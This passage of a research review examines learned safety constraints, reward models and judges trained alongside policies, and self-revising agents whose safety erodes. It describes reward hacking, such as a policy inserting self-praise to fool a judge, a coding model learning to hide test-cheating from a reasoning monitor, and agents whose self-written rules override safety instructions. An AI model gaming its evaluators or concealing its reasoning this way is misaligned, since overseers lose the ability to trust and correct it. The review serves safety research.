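Overly strict constraints cause problems from the first round. An untrained network may assign almost no cost to the expert's behaviour and a high cost to most other behaviour. The policy's cost budget is then close to zero, and the policy may learn nothing. The paper therefore sets the budget to the expert's cost plus a temporary allowance, which starts at 20 for the speed task and 100 for the area task and shrinks to zero during training. This relaxes the constraint on a schedule, whereas in Ding and colleagues' resilient method the amount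 of relaxation depends on the reward at stake.

Random exploration can also make the constraint stricter. Many algorithms reward the policy for randomness, which gives it some chance of visiting every reachable state. The constraint can then increase the difference between the policy's charges and the expert's by forbidding every state the expert never visited, including harmless ones.

More varied demonstrations help a network learn the real constraints. In one experiment with ten goals, the robot had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through, with each step inside a wall incurring a cost of 1. A network trained on demonstrations for a single goal learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the goals. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. One network trained on demonstrations for all ten goals roughly recovered the real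 walls.

Recovering a constraint everywhere takes far more than ten tasks. The paper's condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. In practice, there will be states that neither the expert nor the policy visited during training. The constraint's value there is a guess, and a new task may take the policy into those states.

### Accept-or-reject labels

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) asks the supervisor only whether a run is still acceptable, not which step did harm or how much harm is too much. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened somewhere in between. A network processes the run and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable, and training fits these products to the supervisor's labels.

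Each step's cost is the negative natural logarithm of its factor, so costs add up over a run, as primal-dual training requires. At least 90% of runs should be acceptable, so the budget is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

Taking logarithms makes the constraint stricter than the target. Suppose 90% of runs score 1 and the other 10% score 0.01. The average score is 0.901, so the policy meets the target, but its average cost is 0.46, more than four times the budget. To get within budget, it must reduce the bad runs to 2.3% of the total. The stricter constraint doesn't help when the network wrongly gives a harmful run a high score.

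Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks. A program generated the labels using a limit of 25 on the true cost, and the method had access to neither the cost nor the limit. Its average true cost ended below 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler network, which learned a cost function and a budget as two separate quantities from the same kind of labels, ended above 25 on seven. Low and colleagues point out that this network's total cost and budget can both rise by the same amount without changing any prediction, so the labels don't determine either one.

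An ordinary primal-dual method, trained with the true cost, exceeded 25 on five tasks, but its target was an average of 25, which is less strict than keeping 90% of runs below 25.

### Scarce, coarse and wrong labels

The main experiments used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task. With only 1,000, TraCeS still kept cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, but its reward fell on every task. Its cost rose on six tasks and fell on six. The simpler network exceeded the limit on ten tasks, up from seven in the main experiments. This difference suggests that the design of the estimator matters as much as the number of labels.

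Coarser labels reduced safety more. When the supervisor judged each run every 100 steps instead of every 20, average cost rose from 18.0 to 26.3 on Hopper and from 22.6 to 28.0 on Walker2d, although it fell slightly on Ant. With a single label at the end of each run, average cost on HalfCheetah was 50.8, even with 5,000 labelled runs.

To study wrong labels, Low and colleagues flipped some at random on four tasks, again with 1,000 labelled runs.

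| Task | Cost, no errors | Cost, 5% flipped | Cost, 10% flipped | Cost, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The paper describes cost as near or below the limit at error rates up to 10%. That holds for three tasks, but on Hopper the cost was well above the limit at 5%. Reward also fell, from 494 to 310 on AntRun at the highest error rate.

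Random label errors can make the constraint too strict. If 20% of labels are flipped, an estimator that fits them well gives even a harmless run a score of 0.8. The run's estimated cost is then 0.22, twice the budget, so no policy can comply and the multiplier keeps rising. A very heavy penalty also pushes the policy harder toward behavior whose cost the estimator understates, which may be why cost rose as reward fell.

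Errors in one direction are more worrying. Suppose supervisors never reject a harmless run but miss a fraction m of violations. A well-fitted estimator then gives harmful runs a score of m, and the budget allows them to make up a share 0.105/(−ln m) of all runs. This share is 6.5% at m = 0.2, 15% at m = 0.5, and 47% at m = 0.8. The intended share was 10%, so the caution built into the logarithm makes up for missed violations until m reaches about 0.35.

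That works only if the supervisors' misses are random. If they consistently overlook one type of harm, the estimator learns to treat that harm as acceptable, and training favours it wherever it increases reward. More labels from the same supervisors would reinforce the mistake.

Low and colleagues also ran one experiment with a human annotator, who judged whether the HalfCheetah robot fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs per seed, the robot stayed upright in 66.7% of test runs with their method, compared with 50.0% and 33.3% with two others. Each method had 30 test runs, so the lead over the second-best was five runs. The experiment switched off the environment's reward, so no reward pushed the policy towards mislabelled behaviour.

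### Safety certificates trained with the policy

A rule can be accurate and still come too late. A car at a legal distance from an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop. Control engineers deal with this using a safety certificate, a function φ of the state that is at or below zero where the system can stay safe and positive elsewhere. At each step the policy must satisfy

φ(next state) < max(φ(current state) − η, 0)

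where η ≥ 0 sets how fast φ has to fall. If φ is positive it must come down, and otherwise it must stay below zero. A certificate counts as valid if every state offers at least one action that meets this requirement.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, train the certificate and the policy together. For a robot near an obstacle they use

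φ = σ + x_min^n − x^n − kv

where x is the distance to the obstacle, x_min is the smallest safe distance, and v is the speed at which the distance grows (negative when the robot approaches). Training adjusts the margin σ, the exponent n and the weight k. The loss is the average amount by which the best available policy breaks the requirement.

The policy and the certificate both minimise the same Lagrangian, and the certificate's update is −λ times the gradient of the violation. In the earlier analysis, this update made a learned cost function understate cost. The certificate's loss contains no reward term, but reward still affects the update through λ. When the policy only just meets the requirement, and gives up reward to do so, the violation is zero but λ is positive, so the update keeps making the requirement easier to meet.

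At its extreme, this process can produce a certificate that permits every action. A large negative σ makes φ negative in every state the robot can reach, so every action meets the requirement and the loss is zero. The certificate still counts as valid because the definition requires only that a permitted action exists. The convergence proof doesn't exclude this outcome, since it guarantees only a local optimum and this certificate is one.

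Keeping σ and k at or above zero and n positive would rule it out, because φ would then be positive whenever the robot is inside the minimum distance and getting closer, whatever else training changes. This works because the formula contains a measured distance. Ma and colleagues suggest using neural networks for the certificate in future, which would need a different restriction, such as requiring φ to be positive in a set of known dangerous states.

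In the experiments, training did lower σ and k. The final certificate had σ = 0.096, k = 0.78 and n = 1.15, compared with 0.3, 1 and 2 in a hand-made one. The smaller margin σ loosens the constraint, but the lower exponent n also changes its shape, so the learned certificate is more permissive close to the obstacle and stricter about fast approaches from further away. With a minimum distance of 0.5, it lets the robot approach from a distance of 1 at a speed of 0.58, where the hand-made one allows 0.45. From a distance of 2, it allows only 2.1, where the hand-made one allows 3.45.

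Policies trained with the learned certificate ended with no violations on any of the six Safety Gym tasks, across five seeds, while the hand-made certificate still led to some violations on tasks with larger obstacles. In a separate test of 100 simulated runs, the learned certificate left the robot without a permitted action in 15% of runs before it was trained and in 1% afterward. The robot never entered a hazard in either case.

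The number of actual collisions is the evidence that matters here. Ma and colleagues also report almost no violations of the certificate's own requirement, but an empty certificate would have scored just as well on that measure.

### Which errors correct themselves

The designs differ in what would push them towards leniency and in whether further training would undo it.

| Design | Too loose if | Too strict if |
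|---|---|---|
| Logical rule with learned numbers | No labelled run falls near the true limit, or training stops early | The policy avoids a harmless area, so nobody labels runs there |
| Inverse constraint learning | The expert breaks the rule, or nobody visits a danger | Demonstrations cover too few tasks |
| TraCeS | Supervisors miss violations, or label too coarsely | Supervisors reject harmless runs |
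| Joint certificate | σ can fall without a floor | The starting certificate demands the impossible |

In the first three designs, as with safety critics, harm that the rule fails to forbid leads to a correction of the rule, provided the supervisor or the expert's data can reveal the harm. If labelling stops while the policy keeps training for reward, the rule is no longer corrected, and the policy can settle permanently on harmful behaviour that the rule allows.

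The joint certificate is trained without labels. Its loss falls when the requirement gets easier, whether the old requirement was impossible or just hard to meet. The loss therefore can't show whether a change fixed the requirement or weakened protection. Distinguishing the two requires restricting the certificate's form or counting collisions separately.

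## Language models: judges and reward models trained alongside the policy

People have to judge how harmful a text is, because no instrument can measure this the way a simulator counts collisions. But people cannot review every response a language model writes during training, so a learned evaluator does most of the judging. In some designs the evaluator stays fixed while the policy trains, and in others it keeps learning. In a few, it shares the policy's weights, or the policy judges its own responses.

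### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied primal-dual training to a chatbot. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or unsafe, then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels together trained a cost model.

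The safety labels push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, which gives a limit on cost a fixed reference point. Rankings alone could not have supported a limit, because adding 5 to every cost leaves the rankings unchanged.

Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. Very safe responses can therefore offset a harmful one.

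Within a round of training, the reward model, the cost model and the threshold stay fixed. The policy changes, and so does the multiplier λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − threshold)

Here α is a step size, and the average cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero but makes a small multiplier slow to recover. If α is 0.01, as in the first round, and the average cost stays one unit above the threshold, λ takes about 900 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, compared with 90 under the ordinary rule. The penalty therefore stays weak for longer if λ has shrunk during a long safe stretch and the policy then starts producing a new kind of harm.

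Between rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new responses from the latest policy, had crowdworkers label them, and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. They set the threshold by hand, tightening it from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two. If the threshold had been trained to raise the policy's objective, it could only have loosened.

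Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the responses more helpful. Retraining the cost model twice and letting the multiplier change throughout did not loosen the constraint, as judged by people rather than by the cost model.

The cost model put 95.62% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two. The later data included the provocative prompts and were probably harder to classify, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the policy had learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Within a round, λ depends on the same scores, so only the new labels between rounds can correct such mistakes.

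*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two related algorithms that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model, which removes one learned evaluator that the policy could exploit.

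### Cooper: retraining the reward model at every step

Safe RLHF replaces its evaluator twice, whereas *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates its evaluator at every training step. The task in *Cooper* is mathematics, so the evaluator judges whether an answer is correct.

A simple program can do this by extracting the final answer and comparing it with a reference. Hong and colleagues tested one such program on labelled answers. Of the 360 answers it accepted, 345 were correct, but there were 549 correct answers in total, and it rejected the rest because it could not parse unusual formats. A learned reward model copes better with formats, but a policy can find outputs that fool it. Their method uses the program to train the reward model:

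1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question. The reward model reads the question, the reference answer and each response, and gives a score between 0 and 1.
2. The policy shifts towards the answers that scored above the average of the 16.
3. The software picks one answer that the program accepts. An assistant language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong result, and the program confirms that the new result is wrong.
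4. The reward model's weights change to raise the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

The loss in the fourth step contains no reward term. Its labels depend on reference answers that the policy cannot change, but the policy determines which correct answers are available to choose from.

Hong and colleagues compared this with training on the program's verdicts alone and training on a frozen copy of the reward model. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

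| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.63% | 74.10% | 29.58% | 50.39% |
| Program alone | 57.55% | 76.44% | 34.20% | 56.56% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 30.78% | 20.70% | 36.32% |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.05% | 77.02% | 34.88% | 57.14% |

Hong and colleagues report that the Qwen run with the frozen reward model collapsed around step 120, when its accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to below 52% while the training reward rose to nearly 1. The table gives a much lower accuracy, 29.70%, so either the decline continued or the two figures come from different checkpoints. (They also give this run an average of 38.91% over five benchmarks, but the five scores they list average 29.2%.) With co-training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

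Joint training clearly helped here, and the evaluator showed no sign of growing lenient. The better evidence for this is that the policy's accuracy, measured against reference answers, did not fall. The evaluator's accuracy on a fixed benchmark of labelled answers also stayed near 89.7% throughout, but this is weaker evidence because the reward model that failed when frozen had scored 89.42% on the same benchmark. A fixed set of ordinary answers cannot show how an evaluator will treat the unusual ones that a policy discovers.

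The program alone also prevented the collapse, and the co-trained reward model beat it by only half a point on Qwen's MATH500 score. The method depends on a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer. Most kinds of harm in text have no such checker, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to tasks with clear criteria for correctness.

Not every frozen evaluator fails. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) adjusted a 26-billion-parameter judge's confidence using 1,024 labelled answers, then froze the judge and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it. After 100 steps, accuracy on MATH500 had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key, and they saw no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge. The frozen reward model in *Cooper* was small, about the same size as its policy, and failed only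 after more than 100 steps, so the larger judge or the shorter training may explain why Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no failure.

Even this judge scored answers too highly on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies do exploit other frozen judges, including ones that reason before they score.

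### One set of weights for writing and judging code

In *Cooper*, the policy and the reward model have separate weights. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, studied a single set of weights that learns to write, compare and repair programs. They trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen language model. The adapter had 29.9 million weights, and the whole model had 3.1 billion.

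Each iteration had two phases. In the first, the model wrote programs for short Python problems, and the software ran them against unit tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, minus a penalty for errors such as crashes. The second phase turned the same programs into two kinds of exercises. In the first kind, the model chose the better of two programs. In the second, it saw a failing program with its error message and learned to produce a correct one. The second kind had twenty times the weight of the first. Both phases updated the same adapter. A baseline run used only the first phase.

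The main measure of drift is the KL divergence from the original model, which is zero when the two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 programming problems that neither run trained on. The table shows both runs after five iterations.

| Measure | Original model | Execution reward only | With comparison and repair |
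|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| HumanEval, solved at first attempt | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Held-out problems from the training benchmark | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| Pass rate on training problems | not given | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Average length of programs used in training | not given | about 180 tokens | 95 tokens |

The shared adapter moved about 34 times as far from the original model, even though its run had a stronger penalty on drift. After a sixth iteration, its pass rate on the training problems reached 69.6%, the highest in either run, but its HumanEval score was still below the original model's. The repair exercises did not improve repair. The original model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs, and the trained one fixed 3 of 36.

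Batjargal and Tomuro found that exercises in comparing and repairing programs changed how the model wrote them. Their work does not show the opposite effect, in which training makes the judge lenient. The reward came from running the programs, not from the model's comparisons, so a more lenient judge could not have raised it. They also switched off the exercise closest to enforcing a constraint, in which the model would have labelled a single program correct or incorrect. They tracked coding, drift and repair, but not whether the comparisons became more or less accurate.

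The loss of coding ability is uncertain because each condition had a single random seed and the gap on HumanEval is about four problems. The run with the extra exercises also had more updates, and no baseline matched that number, so some of the drift may come from the additional training. Batjargal and Tomuro give more weight to the divergence and the shorter programs, which are much larger effects.

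The drift shows how strongly two tasks can interact through shared weights. The second phase dominated the adapter's movement even though it had been scaled down to 2% of its nominal strength. If a judge used as a constraint shares weights with the policy, training the policy for reward could move the judge by a similar amount, in either direction.

Some of the largest models already act as both policy and judge. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's policy serves as its own reward model, guided by written criteria, and Kimi K2 gets part of its reward from critiquing its own answers. They add that neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated, for example whether about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right.

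### Majority vote as the reward

A model can also supply its own reward by voting, without any judging. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a language model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Every solution that ended in the most common answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. The training never used the correct answers.

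On two of three training sets, this worked about as well at its peak as training on correct answers. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did with correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached with correct answers, and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers kept improving the model.

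The fall coincided with a jump in the self-assigned reward and in the KL divergence from the original model. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Giving one answer to everything guarantees agreement, so it earns the highest possible reward. A similar collapse occurred on another training set after more than two passes through the data.

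*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an odder example from science questions. At step 846, a model trained on majority votes correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct top speed of a wheel, then also answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the other attempts had also ended in 0.

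Shared weights can make an evaluator stricter or more lenient, but when the evaluator is a majority vote on a single question, each update that makes the majority answer more likely also makes it more likely to win the next vote. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various others 15% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins every vote. Training then raises its probability from 45% towards 100%, so the reward rises while accuracy falls from 40% towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in general that training on this reward makes the policy converge on its own most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

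This resembles a constraint whose cost is underestimated. The rule of agreeing with the majority stays the same, but the measured error falls to zero while the true error grows, so the training log looks best when training collapses.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak. This preserves the gains but brings back the external labels the method was meant to avoid, though far fewer of them.

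Preventing collapse may also be easier than reversing it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, adding a bonus to keep its answers varied. When the bonus was too small, the model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. In one version of the majority reward, bonuses that prevented collapse in a model with varied answers were too weak to reverse it in a model that had already collapsed. If judges behave similarly, a judge that has failed may not recover when its original settings are restored.

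### Why wrong votes do little damage at first

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how majority voting can work even when training reinforces wrong majorities, by looking at the whole batch of questions instead of each one separately. All the questions update the same weights, and in the paper's measurements, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question came from that question's own contribution. A wrong vote therefore matters only if it pushes the weights in the same direction as many other wrong votes.

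They split the error in an update into two parts. One part lies along the correct update and only makes the step shorter. The other points sideways. If the errors and the correct updates are equally large for each question, the size R of the sideways part, relative to the correct update, is given by

R² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

where B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong vote. The two ρ terms measure how similar the directions are from one question to the next, ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the correct updates.

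Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong and ρ_g is 0.022, a value Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), the sideways part is 21% of the correct update in a batch of 256 questions and 7% in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as similar to each other as the correct updates are, it is 35% and 31%, and no batch size brings it below 30%.

In that model, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The update kept its direction when Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of correct labels at random, but lost it when they flipped the same fraction by a shared rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. A learned reward model also fell measurably short,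 because it gave higher scores to the same kind of response on every question.

This fits both stages of the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues. Early on, a model makes different mistakes on different questions, and the mistakes largely cancel out. Once it starts giving the same answer to every question, all the errors point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues caution that their result describes single updates at the checkpoints they examined. Over a full run, training on correct labels still gave better results.

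If a learned judge used as a safety constraint overlooks harmful advice whenever it sounds technical, it makes the same error across prompts, and larger batches do not remove it. The result suggests that a judge that is wrong more often, but unpredictably, could do less damage.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes such a shared error. The developers trained a language model to predict what a computer system would return after an agent's action, and another language model scored the predictions. The policy learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a statement that the operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, because this raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. In response, the developers hid the policy's reasoning from the judge and required exact matches where the correct output was predictable. They also combined the judge's scores with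 rule-based checks in a ratio of nine to one.

### Co-evolution with and without outside labels

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys methods that update the evaluator along with the policy. The argument for this is that a fixed evaluator's scores become less reliable as the policy changes and produces outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from. But when both are updated, they can adapt to each other and settle on a shared shortcut. Wang and colleagues argue that avoiding this requires either outside information, such as human preferences, or an evaluator trained as the policy's opponent.

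Wang and colleagues' main evidence that outside information is needed comes from URPO, a method that trains a single model as both policy and judge. With only self-generated rewards, URPO often failed to produce a reliable judge, and it needed human preference data to do so. Their example of the adversarial approach is APO, which trains the reward model and the policy in turn against each other, much like the design in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. Retraining the reward model more often does not always reduce exploitation. In work that Wang and colleagues cite, it did so only with particular choices of update and data.

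*Cooper* and the majority-vote experiments fit this account well. Both change the standard for a good answer while the policy trains. *Cooper* ties that standard to reference answers, and its policy kept improving. Majority voting uses the policy's most frequent answer as the standard, and training eventually collapsed. The comparison is loose because the two used different models, data and lengths of training, and voting also worked for hundreds of steps before it failed.

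The single-adapter study fits less well, because the model drifted even though its reward came from unit tests, a reliable outside source of information. Reliable labels can keep the reward accurate without protecting everything else stored in the same weights.

Wang and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Baker and colleagues that comes closer to a safety constraint. A monitor read a coding model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on its tests. When training began to penalise what the monitor flagged, the model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. The monitor's standard hadn't changed, so the policy was evading it. Retraining such a monitor on what it currently catches would not help, because it cannot detect the cheating that remains. The correction has to come from evidence outside the monitor, such as an inspection of the code.

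### The missing test with a safety constraint

Nearly all the experiments above measure whether answers in mathematics, science or code are correct. Only Safe RLHF trains the policy under a limit on harm and measures the result with human labels, and it keeps the cost model fixed while the policy trains. None of the experiments continues to train a judge of harm, or has it share the policy's weights, while rewarding the policy for something that conflicts with the judge's verdict.

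Results about correctness may not apply to safety constraints, because in mathematics a policy that gets better at solving problems both earns more reward and makes fewer errors for the evaluator to catch. Under a safety constraint, some of the reward is available only through harm. If a policy can earn more by giving detailed answers to dangerous questions, it keeps an incentive to find harmful answers that the evaluator accepts, however capable it becomes. That incentive could therefore last longer than in *Cooper*.

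A harm judge, however, starts with an advantage over a majority vote. It can learn from human labels before training begins and keep them in its training data, which gives it a fixed standard that a vote lacks. The earlier calculation raised the question of how much weight such labels need, relative to the reward at stake, for a learned cost function. These studies don't measure that weight for language models.

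The test suggested for safety critics would also work for a judge of harm. Researchers would save copies of the judge during training and use human labels to measure each copy's errors. They would then compare its errors on new responses from the current policy with its errors on a fixed set of harmful responses. Running the test both with a judge that shares weights with the policy and with one that has separate weights would show whether sharing makes the judge more lenient or easier to exploit.

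## Before-and-after tests of agents that revise themselves

Researchers have run a simpler test on whole agents, measuring how safely they behave before and after they revise themselves to do better at tasks. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so it can run code, browse the web or send messages. A self-evolving agent also changes itself between tasks to improve at later ones.

These agents have no separate budget, cost function or multiplier. Their safety depends on a tendency to refuse in the model's weights or an instruction in its files, and self-improvement changes those same weights and files.

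### Four routes of change

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines misevolution as self-revision that leads to undesirable or harmful results. The paper tests changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that handles a task).

To test the effect of changing a model's weights, Shao and colleagues compared published models from before and after self-training. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Running the code shows whether a solution is correct, and correct solutions earn reward. AgentGen trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on planning tasks in environments that a language model had generated. Every model from these two projects became less safe. When Shao and colleagues repeated Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the model every 10 steps, the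 share of safe answers fell gradually.

Safety fell even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on tasks of increasing difficulty, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Absolute-Zero is weaker evidence about constraints than it looks. Some of its starting models were base models, which have not been trained as assistants, so they had few deliberately trained refusals to lose. AgentGen started from a model that Meta had already tuned as an assistant, so its decline is stronger evidence.

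An agent's memory can change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a coding system, condenses past attempts into written strategies and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 software problems, then asked it for 160 pieces of malicious code. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent did not refuse, but its answer did not count as a successful attack.

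In another memory experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. Each of 40 cases gave a model a history of actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. One medical agent, whose history favoured reassurance, recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the memories, but with them the unsafe rate averaged 71.8%. Misleading memories can therefore make a model act unsafely, but the experiment did not measure how often an agent would acquire them.

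A simulated customer-service agent behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, which searches for the arrangement of model calls that solves the most programming problems. The best arrangement made three independent attempts, followed by a selection step that chose among them. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues traced the drop to the selection step, which tended to pick more detailed answers, even when those answers contained malware.

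If each of three attempts refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the choosing step always passed over refusals, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). Attempts at the same request are probably correlated, so the true effect should be smaller, but a system can still become less safe without any change in its underlying model.

The tool tests have no "before" measurement, so they can't show a decline. Eight models each created a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. They acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents imported software with hidden malicious code, even the best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time.

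### How far the repairs worked

Shao and colleagues tried a short round of safety training for the weights and added instructions for the other routes. For memory, for example, they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently.

| Route and measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safe answers, Absolute-Zero 7B | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
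| Memory: refusals, SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful attacks, SE-Agent | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: unsafe actions, hand-written histories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: refusals, AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful attacks, AFlow | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Tools: refusals of malicious software, Qwen3-235B | not measured | 7.28% | 69.0% |

The instructions reversed between a fifth and two fifths of the damage for memory and workflow. The large gain for imported tools suggests that the model could often detect malicious code but did not check for it unless told to. Shao and colleagues proposed but did not test automated security checks for tools that agents create themselves.

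### SEABench: revision without training

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies only agents whose weights stay fixed. Each agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files of a fictional user's email, calendar entries, health records, finances and similar data. Depending on the test, it may rewrite its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its reusable tools.

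Each of 48 sequences begins with five tasks during which the agent can revise itself. It learns whether it completed each task and gets up to three attempts. It never sees a safety score, so it revises itself using only feedback about task success. The researchers then switch revision off and give the agent five safety tests, all of which it can complete without doing harm. A paired agent that never revised itself takes the same tests.

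Across three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), the revised agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the paired agents. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the paired agents failed none.

That zero results from how Das and colleagues searched for tests. They first kept only safety tests that the unrevised agent passed, then reworded each one up to five times, looking for a version that only the revised agent failed. They also favoured early tasks that led to revisions relevant to the later test. The 43.9% therefore shows that such failures can be found, but does not measure how common they are in ordinary use.

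Across all 3,435 wordings that the search tried, the revised agents failed 1,105 (32.2%) and the unrevised agents failed 833 (24.3%). This count is less selective, so its gap of about 8 percentage points is a better guide to the size of the effect, although the search was still directed towards failures by the revised agent. The paper also calculates its very small p-values as if the wordings were independent. Many are variants of the same task, so the p-values overstate the certainty.

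In the same count, the revised agent alone failed on 514 wordings, and the unrevised agent alone failed on 242. Any single failure is hard to explain because agents behave differently from run to run, and some of the 514 failures would probably have occurred without any revision.

Das and colleagues had Kimi K2.5, one of the language models under test, judge whether an earlier revision caused each selected failure. They acknowledge that their comparison attributes failures only to self-revision as a whole. Attributing a failure to a particular revision would require a second agent that differed from the first only in that revision, which they leave to future work.

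Reading the revisions reveals plausible causes. Some agents turned a useful shortcut into a rule for "all future" tasks, and the new rule took priority over an earlier safety instruction. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have done so by default. An engineer could spot these loosened rules by comparing two versions of a file.

Revised tools led to failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools. A flaw inside a tool may never appear in the reasoning of the agent that uses it.

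### Gradients and selection for success

Safety fell in agents whose weights never changed, so the effect doesn't require a reward gradient, and selection can be enough to produce it. Suppose a tenth of an agent's notes advise skipping a confirmation step. Tasks succeed 60% of the time with such a note and 50% without one, and notes survive in proportion to their success. After one round, 11.8% of the notes give this advice, and after ten rounds 41% do.

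If skipping the confirmation didn't affect success, the share would stay at about 10%. As with a trainable budget, the drift depends on how much reward the agent gets from the harm.

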